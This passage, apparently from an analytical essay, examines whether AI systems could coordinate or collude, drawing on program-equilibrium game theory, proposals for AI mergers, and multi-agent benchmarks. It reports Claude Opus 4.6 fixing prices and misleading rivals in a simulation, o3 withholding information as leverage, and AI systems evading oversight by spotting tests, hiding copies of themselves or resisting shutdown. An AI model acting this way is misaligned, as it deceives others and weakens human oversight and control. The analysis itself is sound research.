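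AI agents have already struck such deals in simulations. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reports in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, while running a simulated vending machine business, persuaded three competitors to fix prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It also sent competitors who asked for advice to expensive suppliers, which shows that an agent can keep to one arrangement with its rivals while deceiving them about something else. This is one anecdote, but few experiments with AI agents involve four parties with conflicting aims and an explicit agreement.

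There are reasons to doubt that any of the exact numbers apply to self-improving AI systems. The Q-learning programs had hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn from failure, and nobody can rehearse a race to self-improve that often. A student who misjudged the others lost 30 cents and played again. Sellers saw what had happened after each round, and cheating in one round did not make them stronger in the next. A system that secretly improves itself might go unnoticed and be stronger afterward.

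The trust problem probably does carry over, because it does not depend on human psychology. Anyone who picks 7 in the minimum-effort game is betting that everyone else will too, and each added player makes that bet riskier unless the players' choices are linked. A more intelligent player would see this at least as clearly as a student does, but thinking harder about its own position would not remove the doubt. It would need some way to find out what the other players are going to do.

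## Can AI systems agree by reading one another's code or merging their aims?

Programs can learn about one another in a way people can't, by reading each other's code before they act. Two AI systems might even merge, handing control to one successor that pursues a compromise between their aims. In a 2019 essay, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that AI systems will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can, with merging as his main example. If he is right, the advantage Salib sees in small numbers hardly matters, because a hundred systems could agree almost as easily as two.

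### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the others' code as input and then acts for its player. The game is in a program equilibrium when no player can do better by submitting a different program.

The simplest such program holds back if the other program is identical to it and races otherwise. If A and B both submit it in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, both hold back and get 3 points each. If A submits any other program, B's program races, so A gets at most 1. Mutual restraint is therefore stable in a single round, without an inspector or a penalty. It is stable even under causal decision theory, because A's choice of program causes B's response.

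The method works for any number of players. Tennenholtz proved that suitable programs can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. But adding even a comment to one copy makes the two versions defect against each other.

The test is at least easy to run on neural networks, since a computer can compare two files of weights without interpreting them. It might help copies of one model, but models from rival companies would always fail it. Each system could instead keep a list of approved partners, but someone would have to draw up the lists in advance and add every new system to all of them.

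### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more tolerant program called FairBot. It looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If the rules of proof are sound, no other program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate in return.

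What two FairBots do when they meet is less obvious. Each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, which suggests that both searches will fail and both programs will defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, says that he put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists without giving hints, and all of them got it wrong at first. In fact the programs cooperate. The argument goes like this, with *P* standing for "both programs cooperate":

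1. Suppose there were a proof of *P*. It would show each program that the other cooperates.
2. Each program would then have the proof it was looking for, so both would cooperate and *P* would be true.
3. Anyone who can read the code can follow these two steps. So it is provable that *if P is provable, then P is true*.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that whenever a system of arithmetic can prove a statement of that form, it can prove *P* itself.
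5. So a proof of *P* exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that the third step only works out what the code would do if a proof existed, without assuming that one does. Real programs can't search forever, so Critch proved a version of the theorem for searches with a limit on the length of the proof. If the limit is high enough, the programs cooperate even when different people wrote them in different programming languages.

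Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect end up defecting, because Löb's theorem produces a proof of defection, even though the program's rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also proved that when this program meets a FairBot with a limited search, it cooperates and FairBot defects. This settled, for their proof system, a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) had left open in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. Critch and his co-authors argue that even single games between programs that can read each other's code remain counterintuitive and poorly understood. Such programs can therefore reach a bad outcome despite full access to each other's code, even when their rules seem cooperative.

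Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies but takes advantage of any program that cooperates with everyone. AI systems that can read each other's code might likewise exploit systems that cooperate unconditionally.

### Cooperation by simulation

Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. A program could instead run the other program to determine what it does. But if each one starts by simulating the other, the simulations never end.

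Oesterheld found a way around this in 2019. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates immediately. Each program back up the chain copies that move, so both original programs cooperate. With a 5% probability, the chain is about 19 simulations long on average.

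The 5% also means that a cheat can occasionally exploit the program. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a system that always races against this program gets 5 points one time in twenty and 1 point otherwise. It averages 1.2 points, well below the 3 it would get by holding back.

### When there are three programs

The proof argument also works for more than two programs. Suppose each of three programs cooperates if it can prove that the other two will. A proof that all three cooperate would meet every program's condition, so the same five steps apply, as they would for a hundred programs. But if one of the hundred defects, or if its code is too hard to reason about, the other 99 defect as well. Larger groups also face the risk that several members will change their programs together.

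Simulation may never finish once a third program joins, because each program then has two others to simulate. With a 5% chance of stopping, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, which leads to about 600 simulations ten levels down. Cooper and colleagues show that such a process usually never finishes, and with these numbers it would finish only about one time in 19.

In some games a program needs to simulate only one of the others, chosen at random, and copy it. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 point to everyone's score, while each defector keeps 2 points for itself. A player that defects gains 1 point directly. With a 5% chance of stopping, each of the other two then defects about 90% of the time, so the first player loses about 1.8 points. Defecting therefore lowers a player's score overall, and the programs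 don't have to identify who defected first.

This shortcut fails if the players have to punish only the culprit. In another of the paper's games, player 1 can take points from player 2 and give them to player 3, or the reverse. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 2 may be cheating, or it may be retaliating because its own simulation showed player 3 defecting. Player 1 can't tell which of them to punish. AI systems would need to solve the same problem if their agreement allowed sanctions against individual members.

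Cooper and colleagues solve this problem with random numbers shared by all the programs. The numbers place each program at some round of an imaginary repeated game. A program at round five simulates every program at rounds one to four and responds to the whole history, including who defected first. The simulations always end because each one is set at an earlier round than the program that runs it. This method lets simulation support nearly every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can, for any number of players. With *n* players, the number of simulations still multiplies by at least *n* at each level, but most are duplicates, so programs that store their results need only *n* different simulations per round.

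Some agreements are impossible without shared random numbers. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Two pirates who both hire a lawyer can force a fair split of 9 each, but one lawyer alone changes nothing. If the pirates are programs that randomise separately, one loyal pirate may detect a planned defection in its simulations while the other misses it. Only one of them then hires a lawyer, and the defection succeeds often enough to be profitable. The paper proves that no program in a broad class of simulators can sustain full cooperation in this game. The reason, as in the three-player games of Borgs and colleagues, is that two punishers have to act together.

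Rival AI systems could easily agree on a public source of random numbers. Getting a working copy of a rival to simulate would be much harder, because a company would have to give its competitors the weights of its best model, and the competitors would have to run it safely. The theory also assumes that a program can't tell it is being simulated, but a capable model might notice and behave better than it would in reality.

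### Seeing only part of a rival's code

A system might show its rivals only some of its code, or show them one program and run another. In the extreme case, each side can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other side but behaves differently. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the stable outcomes are then exactly those of the ordinary game, in which neither side sees any code, so both sides defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

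Partial information can be enough if it reveals something about behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs that met in pairs, with more successful programs becoming more common over time. Each program got an imperfect signal about which program it was facing, and cooperated if it was confident enough that the other was a kind it would cooperate with.

Full cooperation appeared abruptly as the signals improved. When programs had to be 80% confident, no population cooperated fully if the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the other program, but every population did at 48%. When programs had to be only 50% confident, signals that removed 14% were enough. When they had to be certain, they needed complete transparency. Mutual defection remained possible at every level, since always defecting is a best reply to a program that always defects.

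These were toy programs that interacted only in pairs. Larger groups would presumably need better information, just as they need more trust in a stag hunt.

Inspectors with access to a real AI system's machines could check which weights are running, but finding out what aims those weights give the system is harder. In 2026 investigators still relied on models' written reasoning and behaviour in simulated jobs, and neither would reassure a rival that suspected deception. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a model can misbehave on any input outside a set of tests, and that tests deter this only if the model can't distinguish them from real use.

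Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, might eventually provide better evidence. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues expected it to help one agent reason about another's behaviour, but wrote that much work remained to connect their toy programs with large neural networks. At that point, an agreement that relied on reading a rival's aims would have had little evidence to support it.

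### How a merger would work

Dai set out the idea of merging in a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?* (2008). He starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and work with incomplete information about each other. If they merge, they avoid some of this, but must then keep making sure that managers and staff serve the owners.

Dai thinks AI systems could avoid that cost too, by building a new AI that maximises a weighted average of their aims and transferring everything they own to it. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it, which he thinks is much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. He concludes that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one.

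Here is an example with invented numbers. A controls 60 units of computing power and B controls 40. Each spends a fifth of its units guarding against the other, so 48 units serve A's aim and 32 serve B's. A merged successor would need no guards and could use all 100. If it spends *a* units on A's aim and *b* on B's, let it maximise

*w* ln *a* + (1 − *w*) ln *b*,

where *w* is the weight on A's aim. The logarithms mean that each extra unit adds less than the one before. With this formula, the successor does best by spending exactly the share *w* on A's aim. A gains from the merger if *w* is above 48%, and B gains if it is below 68%. If they split the 20 saved units equally, *w* is 58%.

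A third system, C, arrives with 50 units. The successor and C each spend a fifth of their units on guards until they merge as well.

| Units spent on | A's aim | B's aim | C's aim | Guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B separate | 48 | 32 | – | 20 |
| A and B merged | 58 | 42 | – | 0 |
| C arrives | 46.4 | 33.6 | 40 | 30 |
| C merges with the successor and they split the savings equally | 55.1 | 39.9 | 55 | 0 |
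| All three bargain together from the start and split the savings equally | 58 | 42 | 50 | 0 |

The new merger has to reset the overall weights. C's aim gets about 37%, and A's falls from 58% to about 37%. C and the existing successor also have to check each other and the system they build together. The 58 to 42 ratio between A's aim and B's can stay the same, because neither A nor B still exists to renegotiate it.

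Merging one at a time therefore keeps the number of deals down, since a hundred systems need only 99 mergers. But the order affects each system's share of the savings. In the table, C does better when A and B have already merged, because it then faces one negotiator and claims half the savings instead of a third. If A and B expect C to arrive, they have a reason to wait for it before merging.

### Mergers that a system would refuse

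A weighted average doesn't always produce a deal that both sides would accept. Dai raised this problem himself two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). Suppose one AI scores 1 point if at least 60% of the universe becomes paper clips and 0 otherwise, and another AI has the same rule for staples. They can't both succeed, but a war could leave both with 0.

A successor that maximised the average of these aims would pursue whichever was slightly easier and ignore the other. The AI with the harder goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. It might agree to a coin toss, but a successor that follows standard decision theory would never prefer a coin toss to the better of the two options. So the only successor both AIs would agree to build might be one that is irrational by that theory. This difficulty doesn't appear in the example with A, B and C, because diminishing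 returns there make it worthwhile to serve every aim a little.

Differences in belief can also keep AIs from merging. In Dai's second case, two AIs find a locked safe. Its contents are worth 3 points to each of them, and trying a combination uses up 2 points. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Separately, each expects 2.7 points from trying its own guess, so it tries. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 points from trying it, and leave the safe alone. Both AIs would therefore refuse to merge. With three AIs and three different guesses, the successor would expect only 0.9 points from trying each one.

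A more complicated successor could handle these cases, for instance by committing to a lottery or by letting each original system's beliefs govern that system's share of the resources. The parties would then have to agree on much more than a set of weights, and check that the successor would follow the whole agreement.

### Dai and his critics

The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that advanced machines would keep the peace among themselves by law, and that people could live safely under the same law. Dai answers in his 2019 essay that machines able to merge would not need law between them. Hanson finds it implausible that AI will be so much better at coordination. He argues that many things affect coordination, and that even parties with perfectly matching values can coordinate badly.

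Dai thinks most real-world coordination costs come from conflicting values. The evidence so far gives Hanson some support. The larger groups in the minimum-effort game and the July agents had little reason to work against one another, yet both sometimes coordinated badly. A merged successor running as thousands of instances would also have to divide its work and pass information around, so merging can resolve disagreements without making the instances work well together.

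Critics also question whether neural networks will have explicit aims that anyone can average. Dai replies that the systems might isolate the parts of their networks that encode their aims and train a successor on a weighted average of those parts. Systems whose aims were too hard to isolate might lose out to systems that could merge.

That may be right in the long run, but merging is unlikely to support an agreement to hold back from self-improvement. Salib's systems agree to hold back because they don't know how to build a successor with the aims they intend. A joint successor carries the same risk, since it might discard both parties' aims. Merging is therefore about as dangerous for them as self-improvement until they can solve this problem, at which point they no longer need to hold back. Merging could still matter a great deal after that.

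Merging could also weaken human control. Dai points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seems unable to merge with one that doesn't. If merging gives AI systems an advantage over rivals that can't do it, developers might feel pressure to build systems that people can't shut down.

Bargaining is another obstacle. In the example, A and B both gain from any weight between 48% and 68%, and each could hold out for more. Dai thinks enforcement is usually a bigger problem than bargaining, and that AIs with access to their own aims could use a formal rule to divide the gains. But different rules can give different results. An equal split of the savings gives A's aim 58 units, while a split in proportion to what each side brought gives it 60. With more parties, there are more rules to argue over, and groups of members can threaten to merge without the rest.

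Finally, software may be harder to punish than people, because a program that breaks a deal might copy itself elsewhere and continue under another name. Copying also complicates Dai's claim that one check is enough. Before the merger, A could hide a copy of itself and some of its resources, so B has to verify what A hands over as well as what they build together. A hidden copy would be less dangerous if it needed a large, visible supply of chips to improve itself.

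### Promises between parties whose power is changing

The philosopher Simon Goldstein examines another threat to agreements in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. He writes about conflict between AI and people, but his argument also applies to rival AI systems. It begins with the puzzle of why wars happen. Suppose A and B are equally strong, and a fight would destroy a fifth of the resources they want. Each can expect 40% of the total from fighting, so both would do better with a peaceful split that gives each more than 40%.

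They may still fight because they disagree about who would win, though reading each other's code could reduce that disagreement. They may also fight because their relative power is changing, and the side growing stronger can't credibly promise to respect today's deal.

Suppose this year's resources are worth 1 and all later resources are worth 9. If B fights now, it can expect 4, which is half of what the fight leaves. If it waits, A will improve itself and have a 95% chance of winning any later fight, so B's position will be worth only about 0.4. Even if A gives B all of this year's resources, B ends up with about 1.4, so B fights now. A might sincerely offer to be generous later, but B has no reason to believe that a much stronger A would honour the offer.

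Slower change leaves more room for a deal. If A's chance of winning rises only to 55% this year, B's later position is worth 3.24, and A can keep the peace by giving B about three-quarters of this year's resources. Goldstein, citing the political scientist James Fearon, says that rational parties may still be able to bargain when power shifts gradually. The sudden jumps in power that self-improvement might bring are more dangerous.

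Self-improvement is also hard to compromise on. Goldstein observes that a deal allowing limited self-improvement also allows a limited shift in power. Each concession could then change who has the stronger bargaining position in the next round of talks.

Readable code doesn't solve this by itself. B may be able to prove that A's present code will keep a promise, but a self-improving system can replace its code. B would also need to know that every later version of A would keep the promise, and even A may not know that. A completed merger would end the problem, because no separate party would be left to grow stronger. But a merger is hard to reach, since a party that expects to be much stronger next year will want to wait until it can get more weight for its aims, while its rival will want to merge at once.

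### Costs that would still grow with numbers

If AI systems eventually learn to read one another's aims and to build successors with aims they choose, some difficulties of coordination would disappear, but others would still grow with the number of systems.

| Cost | Effect of readable aims | Effect of merging | What more systems would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking others | Makes it possible | Needed until the merger is complete | Up to *n* − 1 checks for each system, or *n* in all with a checker everyone trusts |
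| Temptation to cheat | Removed if the others respond to a planned breach | Removed if nobody keeps a hidden copy | More chances that one system is unreadable or hiding something |
| Lying about what a deal is worth | Removed | Remains unless aims are readable | Gets worse if aims stay hidden |
| Dividing the gains | Remains | Remains until the parties fix the weights | More possible splits and more possible coalitions |
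| Shifts in power | Remain unless successors keep old promises | Removed once the merger is complete | More systems that might pull ahead |
| Dividing work and sharing information | Remains | Remains inside the successor | Grows with the number of instances |

Being able to read one another's aims would help AI systems most in bargaining. Mailath and Postlewaite's result that large groups fail to agree depends on members hiding what a deal is worth to them, which these systems could not do. Checking would also take less work than having every pair check each other if all the systems trusted one checking program. But each system would have to verify that program, and Dai saw a similar difficulty in 2008. He suggested that minds unable to merge could rewrite themselves to share an aim, with a trusted third party to enforce the change, but noticed that there would be no third party once only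 two groups were left.

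## How well do AI agents work together as their number rises?

Even a merged successor with a single aim would have to divide its work among thousands of instances. These instances would have no reason to cheat one another, so their only problem would be working together. Researchers have tested this kind of coordination by giving similar jobs to groups of different sizes. Larger groups often do badly, though the results depend on the model and on how the agents share information. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025.

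### Each agent holds part of the data

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents on problems in which no agent had all the data. In the easiest problems, such as finding the largest number in a set, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others. In the middle level, such as computing a running total, agents mainly need to exchange information with their neighbours. In the hardest, such as sorting a long list, any agent may need data from any other.

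The researchers tested groups of 2 to 100 agents on 30 tasks. All the agents in a group ran the same open-weight model from 2025, either DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-Next-80B.

A group could also fail because the problem itself was too hard, so the researchers gave the complete data to a single agent for comparison. They define the relative coordination cost as

1 − SR(*k*) / SR(1),

where SR(*k*) is the success rate with *k* agents and SR(1) is the success rate of one agent that has everything. On middle-level tasks with enough data for ten agents, one GPT-OSS-120B agent succeeded 73.3% of the time and groups of ten succeeded 22.0% of the time. The cost is 1 − 22.0/73.3, or 70%.

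| Number of agents | Cost when one agent can collect the results | Cost when neighbours must exchange data | Cost when anyone may need anyone's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| 10 | 33% | 70% | 85% |
| 50 | 46% | 80% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 62% | 100% |

The amount of data grew with the group, so the single agent also did worse on larger problems. On the easiest tasks, its success rate fell from 97% with two agents' worth of data to 20% with a hundred agents' worth. Groups of a hundred succeeded 10% of the time, so the 50% drop from a single agent to a group is between two low success rates. The exact drops are also uncertain, because the paper's summary table gives GPT-OSS-120B an average success rate of 34% in pairs, while the figures used to calculate the drops average 62%.

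In 37% of the runs the researchers examined for failures, agents answered before they had gathered enough information. For example, one agent in a group of a hundred answered after contacting only 28 others. In 30% of runs the agents gave conflicting answers, and in 29% they had all the data they needed but made a calculation error. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

Agents also sent fewer messages to each possible recipient as groups grew. On average, each DeepSeek agent sent its partner nearly three messages when working in pairs, but only about one message for every seven other agents in groups of a hundred. Agents often chose a sensible structure without being told to, such as sending everything to one agent when they had to find a maximum. On the hardest tasks, relying on a central agent made results worse because it could not handle all the data.

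### When helping costs nothing

The agents in Silo-Bench had to combine information correctly as well as share it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a game in which combining it is trivial. Ten agents, all copies of one model, start with different pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece. Agents can ask for pieces, send copies of their own for free, and submit completed tasks.

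Every agent has instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. Sending a piece does not change the sender's own revenue, so even a selfish agent has no reason to refuse. A simple program that always asks, sends and submits completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

The eight models in the study, all from 2025, fell well short of this. To find out why, Yadav and his co-authors automated part of the game. In one version, a program made all the requests, so the model only had to decide whether to share and when to submit. In another, a program answered every request, so the model only had to ask and submit. The table gives results for six of the models as a share of the perfect score.

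| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 could clearly do the work, since it scored 95% when it didn't have to share. It seems to have treated the game as a negotiation. About 39% of its private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece "a great bargaining chip". When the researchers gave senders a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece, o3's output nearly tripled. Agents that expect a conflict where none exists can therefore turn a teamwork problem into something like an agreement problem.

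Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily but was bad at asking for what it needed. It is less clear why o3-mini did much worse when a program made its requests. The paper attributes this to withholding, but o3-mini almost never wrote about withholding anything. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed it instead.

General capability had almost no correlation with performance across the eight models, although the paper's title suggests that more capable models cooperate less. With eight models, the study could detect only a very strong relationship.

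Doubling the group to 20 agents raised the perfect score to about 400 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 79% to 73% of the perfect score, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65% to 51%. DeepSeek-R1 completed no more tasks with 20 agents than with 10, so its share fell from 41% to 20%, though its results varied widely from run to run. o3 did about as badly at both sizes. Yadav and colleagues also report that agents became far less reliable at finishing the tasks they could complete, but their figures for 20 agents match total output divided by 400, which is a different measure from the one they use for 10 agents.

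### Adding agents to a discussion

Agents can also discuss a question together instead of dividing it up. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one to eight copies of a model, which spoke in turn for three rounds. Each copy read everything the others had said so far, and the first copy gave the group's answer at the end. The models were Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024. The smaller versions got worse as more agents joined, while the larger ones generally improved with a few agents and then got worse as more joined.

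A bigger group also produces a longer transcript, and language models can lose track of long texts even when working alone. Li and colleagues therefore padded the conversations with neutral filler to the same length. The larger Qwen model's score in abstract algebra still rose and then fell, from 61% with two agents to 73% with four and 65% with eight. The researchers conclude that coordination overhead causes the decline.

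This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Each subject had only 17 questions, and each group answered them three times. The three scores correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, so the decline from four agents to eight is only four answers. The test makes it less likely that length alone caused the decline, but it is far from conclusive.

Discussion among agents seems to suit some questions better than others. In mathematics, one agent's mistake can spoil every step that follows, and on hard competition problems a single agent reasoning step by step did much better than the groups. But on a philosophy question, a large group recovered from earlier confusion because most of its members kept repeating the right answer.

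Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found a similar peak in practical computer work. They tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents with roles such as solver and tester, using the 2025 models GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Teams of five did best. Some of the decline at seven came from timeouts, so the team of seven might have done better with more time. The larger teams also had more roles and more chances to send work back, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of numbers. The gains from adding agents appeared only when the underlying model was capable enough.

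Very capable models may gain little from teamwork. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. A central coordinator improved results by about 81% on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Errors grew about 17-fold when agents worked independently and about fourfold when a coordinator checked their work.

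Self-improving systems would be far more capable than any of these models. They might lose less in coordinating, but a single copy could also do more alone. The case for using many copies would then depend mostly on whether the work can be split up.

### A shared memory that nobody has to read in full

In both the discussions and the designs with a coordinator, at least one agent has to read everything, so the amount of reading grows with the number of agents. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this limit in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*. At Meta, they developed ScaleMAS, a system that gives agents a shared store of short messages. An agent can add a finished piece of work, search for messages on a subject, or open a particular message. A search returns only a fixed number of results, however large the store is.

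Agents cite the earlier messages they build on, and the search ranks frequently cited messages higher, much as web search engines use links. This helps separate good work from bad without a manager. In a test where agents answered questions from a large collection of web documents, messages that named a correct source received about twice as many citations from other agents as those that named a different one.

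The largest test used up to 128 copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from 2026. The agents looked for 20 contradictions that the researchers had planted in software documentation. One agent found 4% of them, 16 found 29%, and 128 found 51%. Two other designs, which showed every agent the whole group's output, never found more than 7%. On a harder version of the task, one agent running Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, found 11%, and eight found 58%.

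These results show that the decline in the other experiments isn't inevitable. Adding agents still brought diminishing returns, with 128 agents finding only 1.7 times as many contradictions as 16. On a set of mathematical proofs, the gains had mostly stopped by 16 agents. The scoring for contradictions didn't penalise false reports, which may favour larger groups because they can make more guesses.

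With four agents working on the web documents, accuracy was 38% without the store, 47% when each agent could read only its own messages, and 55% when they could read one another's. So about half of the improvement came from agents keeping notes for themselves, and the rest came from sharing them.

A shared store also makes a group less dependent on any one member. In a test where each agent had a 20% chance of missing any given step, a design with a coordinator lost more than half its score because work stopped whenever the coordinator was missing. Eight ScaleMAS agents solved 49% of the proofs when none missed any steps and 22% when each missed 80% of steps. A lone agent that missed 80% of steps solved 2%.

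The agents on July's message board had improvised a cruder version of such a store. This kind of store works well for copies that share an aim, but rivals would find it harder to use. ScaleMAS hides who wrote each message, so nobody could hold a liar responsible. A group of agents could also push a false claim up the rankings by citing it repeatedly.

### Hundreds of agents writing software

Engineers who have run large groups of coding agents describe some of the same problems. Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes coding tools, reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) that the company's agents first had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. To stop two agents taking the same task, the engineers let an agent lock the file while claiming one. Agents held the locks for too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. Without a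 hierarchy, the agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which completed them without coordinating with one another. This let hundreds of agents work on one project, and in about a week they wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. That output shows that the agents could keep working at that scale, but it is weak evidence of the browser's quality.

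In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. At first, many separate tests were failing, so each agent could work on a different one. The agents then moved on to compiling the Linux operating system, which is effectively one huge task. At that point sixteen agents were no more useful than one, because they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

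Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files with an existing compiler and a random selection with the new one. Each agent then ran into different bugs and could work on them separately. This reduced how much cooperation the task required, but didn't make the agents better at cooperating.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the best team size by having 1 to 32 agents write web applications. Teams of about eight used the fewest tokens (small chunks of text that a model reads or writes) per agent. This is a questionable measure of efficiency, because an idle agent also uses few tokens and total token use rose with every increase in team size.

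The researchers propose having specialists deal mainly with a coordinator, which keeps the number of links between agents low. Their system completed 86% of the required functions, compared with 82% for the coding tool Claude Code, but took about a third longer. They did not vary the number of agents in this design, so the claim that it scales better is based on counting links.

### What a hundred times as many researchers would add

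If AI systems take over AI research, these coordination costs will affect how fast they can improve themselves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after full automation, a developer could run at least a hundred times as many automated researchers as there are leading human ones. But research output would probably increase by a smaller factor.

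Growth economists often assume that the output of *N* researchers working in parallel is proportional to *N*^λ. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the output. If λ is below 1, output less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate or obstruct one another's work, and this loss is called the parallelisation penalty.

| Increase in researchers | Increase in output if λ is 0.5 | Increase in output if λ is 0.75 |
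|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

Economists often use a λ of around 0.75 for human research, though they tend to assume this value rather than measure it directly. The value for AI researchers could be quite different, and the game with free sharing allows a rough comparison. When the number of agents doubled, Gemini 2.5 Pro's output rose by a factor of 1.82, which corresponds to a λ of 0.86. The figure is 0.63 for Claude Sonnet 4 and about zero for DeepSeek-R1. But the supply of tasks in that game doubled along with the agents, and doubling the number of researchers in a field may not double the number of good ideas to test.

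Limited computing power could lower λ further. Forethought notes that a fixed amount of it limits how many experiments can run at once, so extra researchers might mostly wait their turn. It also notes that better algorithms have reduced the computing power experiments need over time, which would shorten the wait. Similar copies may also waste effort on the same ideas, as Lambert expects, though a shared memory could help them notice when another copy has already tried one.

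Making each researcher faster avoids much of the penalty that comes with adding more of them. A single copy that thinks a hundred times faster doesn't need to coordinate with anyone. But it still has to wait for experiments, and training a new generation of models could take months.

λ also affects how much rival systems would gain by pooling their research. Suppose four developers each have the same number of automated researchers and share nothing. If they combined them into one team that worked as the formula predicts, each developer would have access to twice as much research as before when λ is 0.5, and 2.8 times as much when it is 0.75. But each would do even better by using the others' findings while keeping its own best ones secret, so the rivals would have to solve the problem of agreeing to share before they could work as a team.

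A restraint agreement between AI systems would be easier to enforce if λ were low. If one system secretly put a hundred times as many copies to work on improving itself, its research would speed up tenfold at a λ of 0.5 and 32-fold at 0.75. The other systems would have about three times as long to catch it at the lower value. Better teamwork among a system's copies could therefore make such agreements harder to enforce.

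## Can large populations of AI agents settle on a common choice?

In the simplest coordination problem, many agents have to make the same choice, several options are equally good, and nobody is in charge. Rival systems would face problems like this even after agreeing on everything important, such as when they choose a message format or the day a pause begins. Large groups of people did badly in the minimum-effort game, where the worst choice was also the safest. Larger groups might do better when no option is safer than another.

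Experiments with such choices can show whether large numbers alone prevent AI agents from agreeing. Because no agent in these experiments gains by deviating from the common choice, the results don't show whether a restraint agreement would hold.

### Following the majority

*AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025; first version posted in 2024) tested groups in which every agent was a copy of the same language model. Half of the agents started with the opinion *k* and half with *z*. The researchers used letters because models tend to favour a word like "yes" over "no". At each step, they picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the others with the letter each supported, and asked which letter it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, and nobody told them to agree.

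In groups of 50, copies of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, within about ten choices per agent. Copies of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The researchers also started with 150 copies of Llama 3 70B and split the group by opinion whenever it failed to agree. The parts kept splitting until they were small. One part with 25 agents agreed quickly.

A single formula describes how nearly all the models chose. Let *m* be the number of agents supporting the first option minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. An even split gives an *m* of 0, unanimity gives 1 or −1, and a split of 55 to 45 gives 0.1. The chance that an agent picks the first option is then

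*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1].

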